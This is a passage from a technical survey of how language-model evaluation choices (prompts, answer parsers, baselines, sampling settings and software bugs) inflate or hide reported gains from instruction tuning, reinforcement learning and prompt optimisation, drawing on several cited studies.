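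Bondielli and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mainly improves how a model turns its preferences into an answer. That is plausible, but ranking statements is also a different task, because the model is given neither the question nor the competing options. When they ranked the options with the question included, as benchmarks usually do, accuracy rose with model size much as it did under prompting. Anyone comparing a model before and after training should use the same kind of ranking for both versions, rather than ranking options for one and parsing replies from the other.

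A threshold can completely hide an ability. Suppose a model must judge whether claims are true, and half of them are. It gives every true claim a probability of 0.45 and every false one 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, it labels all of them false and scores 50%, although a threshold of 0.3 would have given 100%. If training moves the two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.3, the score under the old threshold doubles, even though the model could already tell the claims apart perfectly before training. Evaluators can avoid this by measuring how often a true claim gets a higher probability than a false one. If the model states its probability in words, a parser has to read it first, and can fail in the ways described above.

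A judge model can recognise a correct answer in any wording, but its verdicts depend on its own prompt. Jia and Mu planted errors in a model's reasoning and, where the model still reached the right answer, used a judge to decide whether it had silently ignored the error or openly corrected it. Across 15,336 replies, the share judged silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on which of four prompts the judge was given. On a sample labelled by two people, the best of these prompts matched their labels 84% of the time, while the prompt used for the paper's main results matched only 63%. The two people never disagreed about whether a reply had followed the planted error to a wrong answer, so judging correctness against a known answer is probably much more reliable than judging how a model reached its answer.

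Majority voting helps only when the right answer is the most common one. If an evaluator takes the majority answer from five replies, and each reply gives either the right answer or the same wrong one, the majority is right 68% of the time for a model that is right in 60% of its replies, but only 32% of the time for one that is right in 40%. Voting therefore widens a gap of 20 points to 36. It can also magnify a parsing loss. If 60% of the starting model's replies are right, but the parser can read only half of those and all of the wrong ones, the valid votes split 30 to 40 in favour of the wrong answer, which wins more reliably as the evaluator takes more samples.

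### How much prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed only prompt details that don't affect meaning, such as separators, spacing and capital letters, and found that LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by up to 76 points. Polo, Xu and colleagues argued in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* that benchmarks with only a few prompt templates may not capture what a model can do, and worked on estimating performance across many templates.

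Hua and colleagues argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the reported prompt sensitivity came from rigid answer matching and likelihood scoring. When they had a model judge the answers, scores varied much less from prompt to prompt. But a scoring method can also hide sensitivity. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) points out that likelihood ranking supplies the possible answers, so a model can look robust and still fail when it has to write an answer itself. The losses in *The Format Tax* are also hard to attribute to scoring, since its scoring already ignored format.

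Layout seems to matter less for most recent models. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) measured how well five models followed long lists of instructions. With 40 or 80 instructions, presenting them as prose or as a table changed the scores of four models by about 2.5 points at most. The fifth, Gemini Flash, scored 18.1 points lower with prose than with plain text at 40 instructions. Its visible replies often contained a fragment of what looked like internal rule-checking instead of the essay it was supposed to write, so a better parser could not have recovered an answer from those replies.

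The repair for a particular loss depends on which side is right about it. Evaluators can fix a scoring artefact by applying a better readout to saved replies. If the prompt changed what the model wrote, they need a better prompt and new replies.

### How training removes a parsing loss

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right both before and after training, but a parser can read 75% of its replies before training and 98% afterwards. If being right and being readable are independent, the score rises from 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% to 0.70 × 0.98 = 68.6%. The 16.1-point gain comes entirely from the parser being able to read more of the replies.

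Independence is often a false assumption, although it simplifies the arithmetic. A hard problem may produce a reply that exceeds the length limit, or a model may format its answer neatly only when it finds the problem easy. Given only the 70% and 75%, the score before training could be anything from 45% to 70%, and the score afterwards anything from 68% to 70%, so the same two models could show a gain of 25 points or a loss of 2. Dividing the score by the share of readable replies recovers the 70% only under independence, so it is safer to read a sample of the rejected replies by hand.

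A reward that requires a readable answer trains the model to write answers the parser can read. GRPO samples a group of replies to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards for the group. If the starting model always gets a question right but the parser can read 75% of its replies, the chance that a group of eight contains both accepted and rejected replies is 1 − 0.75⁸ − 0.25⁸, or about 90%. Every reply in such a group is correct, so the rewards differ only because of the format, and the update reinforces whatever made a reply readable. On a question the model never solves, every reply gets zero reward, so the model learns nothing from the group.

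Training can improve a model's formatting without improving its answers. In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026), a half-billion-parameter model followed a required reply template 99.5% of the time after GRPO but scored zero on exact match on all three datasets. The reward presumably gave some credit for format alone. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) found that models also begin to specialise in a task's format at the very start of supervised fine-tuning.

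Liu and colleagues show how much of an RLVR gain can depend on the starting prompt. They scored two maths models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 7B, on five benchmarks with greedy decoding, before any RLVR training. The R1 template in the table comes from DeepSeek's work on R1-Zero, a base model trained directly with reinforcement learning. It describes a conversation in which an assistant puts its reasoning and answer in separate tags.

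| Prompt | 1.5B model, average score (%) | 7B model, average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen's own maths template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

Liu and colleagues then trained the smaller model with the question alone, with Qwen's template and with the R1 template. Given a suitable set of training questions, all three versions reached about 40%. The reported gain would be about 32 points with the R1 template and about 7 with the question alone, even though the trained models scored roughly the same. They conclude that a mismatched template destroys ability that reinforcement learning then rebuilds, and they call for more caution about large gains from pure reinforcement learning.

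The bare question isn't the right prompt for every test. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths competition, the 7B model scored 16.7% with Qwen's template and 0.2% with the question alone. The Llama and DeepSeek base models answered questions more readily with the R1 template than with none. Liu and colleagues hypothesise that Qwen's pretraining data contained questions followed directly by answers, which would explain why its base models need no template.

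The training questions also affected the results. With Qwen's template, training on school word problems alone nearly doubled the smaller model's accuracy on much harder tests, which suggests that the training strengthened reasoning the model already had. With the R1 template, narrow question sets led to a lower final score, so the model needed more varied training questions to overcome the mismatch between it and the template.

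### Separating knowledge from format

A soft prompt can teach a base model the expected answer format without changing its weights, so it can help measure how much the model's score suffers from not following that format. A soft prompt is a short series of vectors placed before the question, in the same numerical form the model converts words into. A program tunes these vectors on examples. Google's *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts* describes the method, which Google researchers presented in 2021.

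Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026) applied soft-prompt tuning to seven models and seven datasets in *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*. They tuned only 10 vectors, which together contain about 0.0006% as many numbers as a 7-billion-parameter model. For each benchmark, they tuned for 80 steps on about 640 training questions, then tested the models on separate questions.

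They scored knowledge and format separately. To score knowledge, they ranked the options by likelihood on multiple-choice tasks, and on open-ended tasks they had a judge model, Qwen3-32B, check whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the reply. To score format, they checked whether the reply exactly matched one of the options, or had the judge assess its form regardless of correctness. Knowledge stayed flat during tuning, while format-following rose to between 90% and 100% after about 40 steps on multiple-choice tasks and about 80 on open-ended ones.

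The soft prompts outperformed both zero-shot and three-shot prompting, and brought the base models' scores close to those of their post-trained versions. Much of the apparent benefit of post-training on these benchmarks may therefore have come from better formatting. Post-trained models can also gain from soft prompts, so tuning prompts only for the base model would bias the comparison in its favour.

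The flat knowledge line is weaker evidence than it looks. Erkan explains that the team chose 80 steps as the point that maximised format-following without a gain in knowledge, so the line is flat partly because of how they chose the stopping point. The judge also gave credit for a correct answer anywhere in the reply, so a base model that loops through several answers gets more chances than a tuned model that stops after one. If both score the same, the tuned model may have become better at picking the right answer.

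A small soft prompt can also carry more than format. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) describes soft prompts that pass on the habits of models trained by reinforcement learning. One of them closed 87% of the gap between a student model's next-token probabilities and its teacher's, mainly by making the student check its intermediate results. It had closed 78% after only 40 updates, while written instructions in the same position closed at most 2.1%. These soft prompts were trained from a teacher model, not from benchmark answers, so the result doesn't show that Erkan and colleagues' prompts taught reasoning. But it does show that freezing the model and keeping the tuning run short don't rule that out. A direct control would be to tune a soft prompt on correctly formatted replies with wrong answers and see whether it reveals as much knowledge.

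Worked examples can likewise improve a model's formatting without improving its accuracy, or the reverse. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) tested models that take speech as input and found that a single example raised Phi-4-Multimodal's compliance with the required format from 60% to 99% on one group of tasks. Accuracy on the tasks stayed mostly stable however many examples the models saw.

Jia and Mu got nearly the opposite result with text. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B on GSM8K and two broader benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, using 50 questions from each for the base model. They wanted responses in the form of a chain of at least three reasoning steps.

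| Benchmark | Base model, no examples (%) | Base model, three examples (%) | Instruction-tuned model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 50 | 76 | 86.5 |
| MMLU | 16 | 70 | 74.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8 | 36 | 57.9 |

Three worked examples raised the base model's accuracy by 26, 54 and 28 points on the three benchmarks, though the accompanying text gives the range as 20 to 54. Compliance with the step format stayed at zero on the first two benchmarks and reached 22% on the third, but the examples may still have fixed a different formatting problem. The base model scored 16% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would give about 25%. This suggests that it often gave no answer the parser could read, although 50 questions are too few to be sure.

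Without examples in the prompt, instruction tuning seems to have added 37 to 59 points. When the base model is given three examples, the difference is about 11 points on GSM8K, 5 on MMLU and 22 on BIG-Bench Hard. These differences are rough because the tuned model answered far more questions under a different prompt, and because a search for a better prompt could try much more than adding three examples.

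## Reinforcement-learning results that shrank against a stronger baseline

Liu and colleagues found that RLVR could appear to add either 7 or 32 points to the same model, depending on the prompt used to measure its score before training. In 2025, similar doubts arose about a series of popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including several that reported gains from rewards that carried little or no information.

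### Training on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and changed only the rule for giving rewards. One rule rewarded correct answers. Another rewarded the answer the model had given most often in 64 attempts before training, whether or not it was right. The other three rewarded any reply containing a boxed answer, any reply that matched a particular wrong answer, and replies chosen at random with 50% probability.

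The starting model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems from a larger maths benchmark. Training with correct rewards for 300 steps raised the score by 29.1 points, and training with random rewards for the same number of steps raised it by 21.4.

Among other model families, the OLMo2 models gained substantially only from correct rewards, and most Llama models stayed flat or got worse with the uninformative ones. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the effect depended on the test. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, held after the model's release, the weak and spurious rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

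Shao and colleagues read the model's replies to find out what random rewards could have taught it. Before training, 65% of the replies contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it predicted the output. It was right in 60.9% of the replies with code and 28.0% of those without. After training on uninformative rewards, about 90% or more of the replies contained code.

That correlation might not be causal, because the model could be writing code mainly for the easier questions. Shao and colleagues therefore made the untrained model begin every reply with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose 15.0 points, from 49.4% to 64.4%, without any change to the weights. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, and that of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in most of its replies, but scored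 higher on the replies without code.

They also tried five complete prompts on the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Prompt | MATH-500 score (%) | Replies with a readable answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default instructions | 49.4 | 78.9 |
| The label "Math Problem:" | 55.8 | 72.1 |
| Prompt from *A Sober Look* | 61.6 | 93.1 |
| Prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo, an RLVR project | 63.2 | 85.4 |
| Meaningless placeholder text | 68.8 | 84.1 |

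The highest score came from a paragraph of lorem ipsum, the mock Latin that designers use as filler, but other random passages did not always help. Formatting explains only part of the differences between prompts, since the "Math Problem:" label raised accuracy while making fewer answers readable. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, asks whether this sensitivity to prompts is a feature or a bug, and notes that it leads different papers to report different baselines.

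### Seven papers with low starting scores

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including three on rewarding a model's own confidence, one on training with a single example, and *Spurious Rewards*. Without rerunning the models, they compared each paper's starting scores with those in Qwen's official releases or in a standardised re-evaluation, and tried to work out from the published settings what had gone wrong.

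Chandak and colleagues found that most of the papers reported starting scores well below the official or standardised ones. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when others evaluated it properly. They concluded that better prompts, parsers, temperatures and length limits could have produced the same improvement without training. Some of the official scores came from prompts with worked examples, while the trained models had none. They concede that this comparison is not fully fair, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt, which require no training.

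The standardised figure for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 is 64.3%, from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). That is 14.9 points above the 49.4% in *Spurious Rewards*. Most of the gap probably comes from the prompt, because Shao and colleagues got 61.6% themselves when they used the prompt from *A Sober Look*. Prabhu co-wrote both *A Sober Look* and the critique, so the figure is not wholly independent of it, but two other research groups also report about 64% for this model.

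The table below shows the trained models' scores from *Spurious Rewards* minus each of three starting scores. "One example" means training with correct rewards on a single question.

| Reward | Trained model (%) | Gain over 49.4 | Gain over 64.3 | Gain over 68.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 |
| Majority answer | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 | 7.7 |
| One example | 75.4 | 26.0 | 11.1 | 6.6 |
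| Wrong answers | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Random | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Any boxed answer | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 | −5.6 |

Random rewards add 6.5 points over the standardised starting score, instead of 21.4, and rewarding any boxed answer adds nothing. Random rewards add only 2.0 points over the starting score with the placeholder text. In the last two columns, only the starting model gets the better settings, which can understate the effect of training.

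A reader of the critique raised the same problem. Better settings might also have raised the trained models' scores, perhaps by the same 15 points, leaving the original gains intact. Running the same evaluation on the base and trained models would show whether they did. The reader also thought 49% believable, because the original Qwen2.5-Math paper reports only 55.4% for the base model with four worked examples. Chandak and colleagues answered that the 55.4% was for the full MATH benchmark, not the 500-question subset. That is true, but if the subset is representative, a nine-point difference would rarely arise by chance, so the settings probably differed too.

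In response to the main objection, they agreed that someone should re-evaluate all the models in the same way, but said that, to the best of their knowledge, the papers' trained weights had not been released. They then asked a narrower question, which was whether reinforcement learning is improving reasoning if different settings at test time can raise accuracy this much. The reader thought the papers gave too little evidence for confidence in their conclusions. The comparison supports that criticism, but not the stronger one that the conclusions were false, because nobody in the exchange had tested a trained model under the better settings.

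Two other results make a uniform 15-point rise unlikely. Such a rise would put the version trained on correct answers at about 93%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured between 76.5% and 79.4% for three other RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Those versions gained 12 to 15 points over 64.3%, roughly half of the 29.1 that Shao and colleagues reported. Shao and colleagues also trained and tested with each of their prompts in turn. The versions using Qwen's default prompt, the "Math Problem:" label and the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt ended up with similar scores, even though their starting scores ranged from 49.4% to 63.2%, so a prompt that raised the starting score mostly reduced the gain.

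The weights for at least one criticised method became available. Shao and colleagues link to a version of Qwen2.5-7B released by the inventors of single-example training, and report that it scores 71.2% on MATH-500. Their own attempt at the method, with a slightly different set-up, reached only 54.8%. They measured 41.6% for the untrained model, while Hochlehnert and colleagues' standardised evaluation measured 64.6%. The released version therefore gained about 30 points over the first baseline or about 7 over the second, and the repeat attempt scored almost 10 points below the second.

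Shao and colleagues revised their paper in February 2026 and kept both headline figures, 21.4 and 29.1. The abstract now warns that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without genuinely improving capability. A summary for the 2026 ICML conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including spurious rewards as a control.

The random-reward control is useful even when the starting score is wrong. The model trained with correct rewards scored 78.5%, and the one trained with random rewards scored 70.8%. That 7.7-point difference is the same whether the starting model is scored at 49% or 64%, and it estimates how much the information in the rewards contributed. Measuring how much either kind of training gained over good prompting still requires a tuned baseline.

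### Which gains survived a common test

In *A Sober Look*, Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine reasoning models, changing one feature of the evaluation at a time. The table gives the largest effects they reported, mostly on the 2024 AIME.

| What changed | Largest reported difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Random seed, which determines the samples drawn | 15 |
| Temperature | 15 |
| Top-p, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens | 8 |
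| Computer hardware | 8 |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 |

The 2024 AIME has only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer raises a score by more than 3 percentage points. Scores on MATH-500 varied much less between seeds. The standard deviation for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 0.5 points, so random variation in sampling can't explain the difference between 49% and 64%.

They then evaluated a large group of published models on the same software and hardware. Each model had its own best temperature and a suitable prompt template, and they averaged ten runs on the smallest benchmarks and three on the rest. Some of the results were:

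| Starting model and trained version | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B to Oat-Zero | 64.3 to 79.4 | 20.7 to 28.0 | 8.7 to 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B to LIMR | 64.3 to 76.5 | 20.7 to 30.7 | 8.7 to 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Open Reasoner Zero | 64.6 to 83.9 | 3.3 to 19.7 | 0.0 to 15.7 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B to DeepScaleR | 84.9 to 87.8 | 28.7 to 37.0 | 22.3 to 30.3 |
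| R1-Distill-1.5B to Open-RS1 | 84.9 to 85.1 | 28.7 to 28.9 | 22.3 to 21.3 |

Reinforcement learning produced the smallest gains in R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model already trained on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The Open-RS team reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. Of the versions trained with reinforcement learning, only DeepScaleR improved reliably across benchmarks.

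Base models gained much more from reinforcement learning (RL) than distilled models did, and their gains on MATH-500 are too large to attribute to chance. The abstract of *A Sober Look* describes the improvements from RL as modest, which fits the distilled models better. Even so, Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 82.9% on MATH-500, higher than any of the three RL-trained versions.

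Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret the flat results on the 2025 AIME as a sign of overfitting to older tests. That may be right for some methods, but Open Reasoner Zero improved by nearly 16 points on the same competition. A model that scores 8.7% solves fewer than three of the 30 problems, so the test may also be too hard for a moderate improvement to show.

### Why random rewards can change a score

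Random rewards contain no information about which replies are correct. Under GRPO, they are as likely to put a correct reply above its group's average as below it, so the average update should be zero.

Shao and colleagues trace part of the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability, by 20% in their experiments. Once a token has risen from a probability of 0.02 to 0.024, clipping blocks further pushes upward but not pushes downward. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so its upward pushes are never blocked. Clipping also blocks downward pushes once a token falls below a lower limit. The net result favours tokens that were already likely, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B included the opening words of a Python solution.

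When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, although individual runs sometimes improved or worsened a lot by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a related explanation, in which clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probability over possible replies.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four training algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B using random rewards. RLOO and REBEL, which follow the expected reward more faithfully, left the score flat. PPO and GRPO, which use clipping, could move it considerably in either direction, and GRPO improved the model with one random seed but made it worse with another. They then tested GRPO on a problem without a language model, in which two options had equal average rewards. GRPO still drifted towards the option that was more likely at the start.

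This supports the clipping explanation but weakens the claim that random rewards reliably help Qwen. Shao and colleagues found consistent gains across several seeds with clipping, while Oertell and colleagues saw performance fall in one run. Anyone using random rewards as a control therefore needs several runs, because one unusually good or bad run could distort how much correct rewards appear to help.

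### Leaked questions or familiar skills

Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test questions in pretraining, and that any training could bring out the memorised answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues this after repeating the experiments with random and inverted rewards. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, accept that leakage occurred but dispute that it caused the gains.

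One test for leakage is to show a model the first part of each test question and check whether it can complete the rest word for word. Given the first 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of MATH-500 questions and Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Neither model completed any questions in Operation, a set of reasoning problems built to need little outside knowledge. Yet training with random rewards raised both models' scores on Operation, by 26.4 points for Qwen and 8.8 for Llama.

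Wu and colleagues propose that poor rewards help when a model already has a high pass@k on a task. Some of their results for Qwen2.5-7B are below. Counterfactual comes from the same collection as Operation, and SynLogic consists of synthetic logic puzzles.

| Test | Starting score (%) | Correct rewards (%) | Random rewards (%) | Wrong-answer rewards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
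| Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Counterfactual | 17.2 | 79.6 | 30.8 | 12.8 |
| SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 | 30.3 |

Correct rewards worked on every test, while random and wrong-answer rewards usually failed where the model was initially weak. The main exceptions are the drop on Counterfactual under wrong-answer rewards and the 8.7-point gain on SynLogic under random rewards.

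Wu and colleagues also use a low baseline. They start Qwen2.5-7B at 40.8% on MATH-500, about 24 points below the 64.6% in *A Sober Look*. If the starting score were 64.6%, random and wrong-answer rewards would appear to have made the model worse, and correct rewards would have added about 6 points instead of 30. The starting scores on Operation and Counterfactual may be too low as well. A model that scores 27.2% with one attempt but often succeeds when given several may be good at the task but poor at choosing its best answer, as Wu and colleagues suppose, or the prompt and parser may be lowering its score.

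The SynLogic gain required more than teaching the model where to put its answer. Rewarding the right format left the score at 1.5%, while rewarding correct answers raised it to 42.6%. A prompt search might still have raised the starting score.

A weak baseline can also affect attempts to explain the gains by studying the network's internals. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers that retrieve memorised answers, and treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. With a poor starting prompt, many questions could meet this criterion because the prompt failed to elicit an ability the model already had.

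### When software bugs weakened the baseline

Researchers can also neglect baselines other than the starting model. A standard recipe for reasoning models is supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions followed by reinforcement learning. Several teams proposed "mixed-policy" methods, which blend the two kinds of training in one stage, and reported that these beat the standard recipe. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that software bugs had weakened the fine-tuned models used for comparison.

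The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, a training program splits each batch of examples into smaller pieces, adds up the gradients (the signals for adjusting the weights) from all of them, and then makes one update. When the optimiser ran on the CPU, DeepSpeed passed it only the gradients from the first piece, so the model processed every example but learned from only a fraction of them, and no error message appeared.

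The other bug was in how the code averaged the loss. Suppose one piece of a batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1. The correct average over all 1,000 tokens is 1.1. The faulty code would average the two averages and get 1.5, giving too much weight to tokens in the shorter piece.

Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without each bug, three times per configuration, and averaged the scores on six benchmarks:

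| Fine-tuning software | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 48.3 |
| Averaging bug fixed | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed bug fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Separate implementation in other software | 53.8 |

The agreement between the last two rows is good evidence that the repairs were correct. The mixed-policy methods ran on software that did not use DeepSpeed, so the larger bug lowered only the baseline's scores. With both bugs fixed, the standard recipe averaged 57.0% on six maths benchmarks, 3.8 points above the best published mixed-policy result. The recipe still beat all the mixed-policy methods in maths when reinforcement learning was stopped after 50 steps instead of 500. On tests of science and general knowledge, one of those methods, SRFT, remained ahead by 62.5% to 59.9%.

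The baseline in SRFT's own comparison was weakened by poor training settings, not by the bugs. It was fine-tuned with a tenth of the learning rate and twice the batch size that other teams used. Limozin and colleagues reproduced that baseline at 48.3%, then switched to the other teams' settings and got 53.8%. This reduced SRFT's lead over fine-tuning alone from 7.6 points to 2.1.

With Llama-3.1-8B as the starting model, the corrected recipe scored 43.7% and the best mixed-policy method scored 21.5%. Part of the 22.2-point gap could come from the prompt, because the earlier teams had given Llama a simplified template after finding that it could not follow the full one. Limozin and colleagues used the full template without trouble, and suspect that faulty fine-tuning caused the earlier difficulty.

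Their comparison does not treat every method equally either. They reran two of the five mixed-policy methods, once each with the original settings, and took the other three from published results. The rerun of one method, LUFFY, averaged 46.3% in maths, below the 50.1% its inventors reported. Tuning the mixed-policy methods as carefully as the repaired baseline might narrow the 3.8-point lead on Qwen, but it would have to help far more to close the gap on Llama.

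## How much of a training gain prompting and repeated sampling recover

A starting model with a working parser and a sensible prompt may still perform far below its best. Before paying for a training run, a developer would want to know how much of the gain better prompting and repeated sampling could achieve without it. Reported results range from prompts that beat reinforcement learning to image requests on which dozens of attempts did not make up for the lack of training.

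### Prompt search against reinforcement learning

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares GRPO with an automatic prompt optimiser, also called GEPA. The optimiser has a language model read records of earlier attempts and rewrite the instructions, without changing the model's weights. The comparison used Qwen3 8B on six tasks, including competition maths, following precise instructions and answering questions that require several documents.

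GRPO used 24,000 rollouts, where a rollout is one scored run of the system on one problem. GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%, while using up to 35 times fewer rollouts (under 700 at the extreme).

GEPA's starting prompts left a lot of room for improvement. For one step of the document-search task, the original prompt listed only the model's input fields and the field it had to produce. GEPA's version for another model, GPT-4.1 Mini, explained that an earlier search had already found some documents, told the model to look for what was still missing, and gave examples. A model trained by reinforcement learning has to learn the purpose of such a step from its scores.

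Prompt search worked better than training at this budget. The result leaves open whether training would have added anything to the optimised prompt, because only the starting model had tuned settings.

A longer GRPO run might have overtaken the prompt, since Agrawal and colleagues mention that recent projects using GRPO typically train on up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. GEPA also gets more information from each rollout, because it can use error messages where GRPO receives only a number. This is an advantage for a developer choosing between them, but it means that counting rollouts understates how much information GEPA received.

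The choice of prompt optimiser can also decide whether prompting or training scores higher. Across the two models Agrawal and colleagues tested, GEPA improved scores by 13% overall and MIPROv2, the leading earlier optimiser, by 5.6%. The difference is about as large as GEPA's average lead over GRPO, so a baseline tuned with MIPROv2 might well have made reinforcement learning look like the better method.

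Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Reality*, ran reinforcement learning from two prompts, one written by hand and the other produced by 30 rounds of automatic search. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct to question people who want over-the-counter medicine, and to stop once the model has enough information to make a recommendation. The reward depended on whether the model correctly continued or stopped, how well targeted its question was, and whether it asked only one question at a time.

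| Total reward | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.174 | 2.431 |
| Trained with the hand-written prompt | 3.272 | 3.145 |
| Trained with the optimised prompt | 3.214 | 3.166 |

The choice of prompt hardly mattered after training, much as in Liu and colleagues' maths experiment, where three templates led to about the same final score. But the table omits the untrained model's reward with the optimised prompt, which is the most useful figure for a tuned baseline. The prompt search raised the average reward from 2.69 to 3.07 on 100 calibration samples. If that 0.38 gain carried over to the test dialogues, prompting alone would recover about a third of the training gain for the 7B model and about half for the 32B model.

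Those fractions are probably too high, because Wei and colleagues measured the 0.38 on the same samples they used to choose the prompt. The two prompts are also very similar. The optimised one calls the model a health consultant instead of a medical assistant and asks for three or four answer choices instead of two or three. The untrained 7B model's main weakness was that it ended the conversation in only 16% of the cases where it should have, which training raised to 93%. Such small changes in wording seem unlikely to fix that weakness. A few examples of properly finished conversations might have helped the untrained model more than the new wording did.

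### Examples with random labels

Worked examples can improve a model's score even when they contain no information about the right answers. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues showed this in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, using Llama 3.1 base models that labelled proposed answers to questions as true or false. They were studying internal coherence maximization (ICM), which trains a base model on labels it generated itself. ICM's inventors had found that it worked about as well as training on correct labels, and Shrivastava and colleagues wanted to know which parts of the method were responsible.

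The first experiment put examples with random labels in the prompt. On GSM8K, four of these examples raised accuracy by about 10 points, to about 61%. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the gain was about 13 points. On Alpaca, a set of instructions and replies, a single randomly labelled example came within a point of several correctly labelled examples.

The GSM8K test set contains one right and one wrong answer to each problem, so guessing scores 50%. Without examples, the model scored about 51%, and anyone relying on that default baseline would have concluded that it could not judge the answers. With sixteen correctly labelled examples, it scored about 68%. Random labels produced about 10 points of this 17-point gain, so most of the gain did not depend on the labels being correct.

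The model could also improve its own labels. In one procedure, Shrivastava and colleagues used its answers without any examples as the labels in an eight-example prompt, then used its answers to that prompt as the labels in a 128-example prompt. They also corrected contradictions, such as two different numbers both labelled as the right answer to one problem. They report that a combination of simple techniques recovered 83 to 100% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones. Fine-tuning repeatedly on labels produced this way recovered 91 to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on correct labels.

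Training with correct labels pulled ahead when the data grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. It gained roughly another 10 points, while the methods without correct labels mostly gained nothing. Shrivastava and colleagues think that larger fine-tuning runs probably teach the model something new, whereas small ones mainly bring out what it already knows. This is plausible, though the larger sets also gave the correct labels more chances to outweigh the model's consistent mistakes.

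A fourth dataset, Gender, shows how uncertain the size of such a gap can be. The original ICM paper reported about 65% accuracy without examples and about 80% with many correctly labelled ones. Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% and 78%, which reduced the gap from 15 points to 3. They do not know why, but suspect that the prompt format was partly responsible. The original prompts ended with a stray space. Llama's tokeniser normally attaches a space to the start of the following word, so after a space on its own a base model mostly predicts a number, whereas the task required "True" or "False". Random labels did not help on this dataset either, and made the model clearly less accurate than it was with no examples.

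The conditions were also favourable, because the labels were roughly balanced and every question had a definite right answer. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets around three difficulties that make the task more realistic, and found no technique that performed reliably on all of them.

### Prompts that help one model and harm another

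*VeriInteresting* (Collini, Hennessee and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on writing Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. It used five kinds of prompt, each with and without three worked examples, and drew 20 answers per task. Of the two benchmarks, Verilog Eval simulates the circuit and compares its output with a reference solution for a fixed set of inputs, while VeriThoughts uses formal methods to check that the circuit behaves exactly like a reference design.

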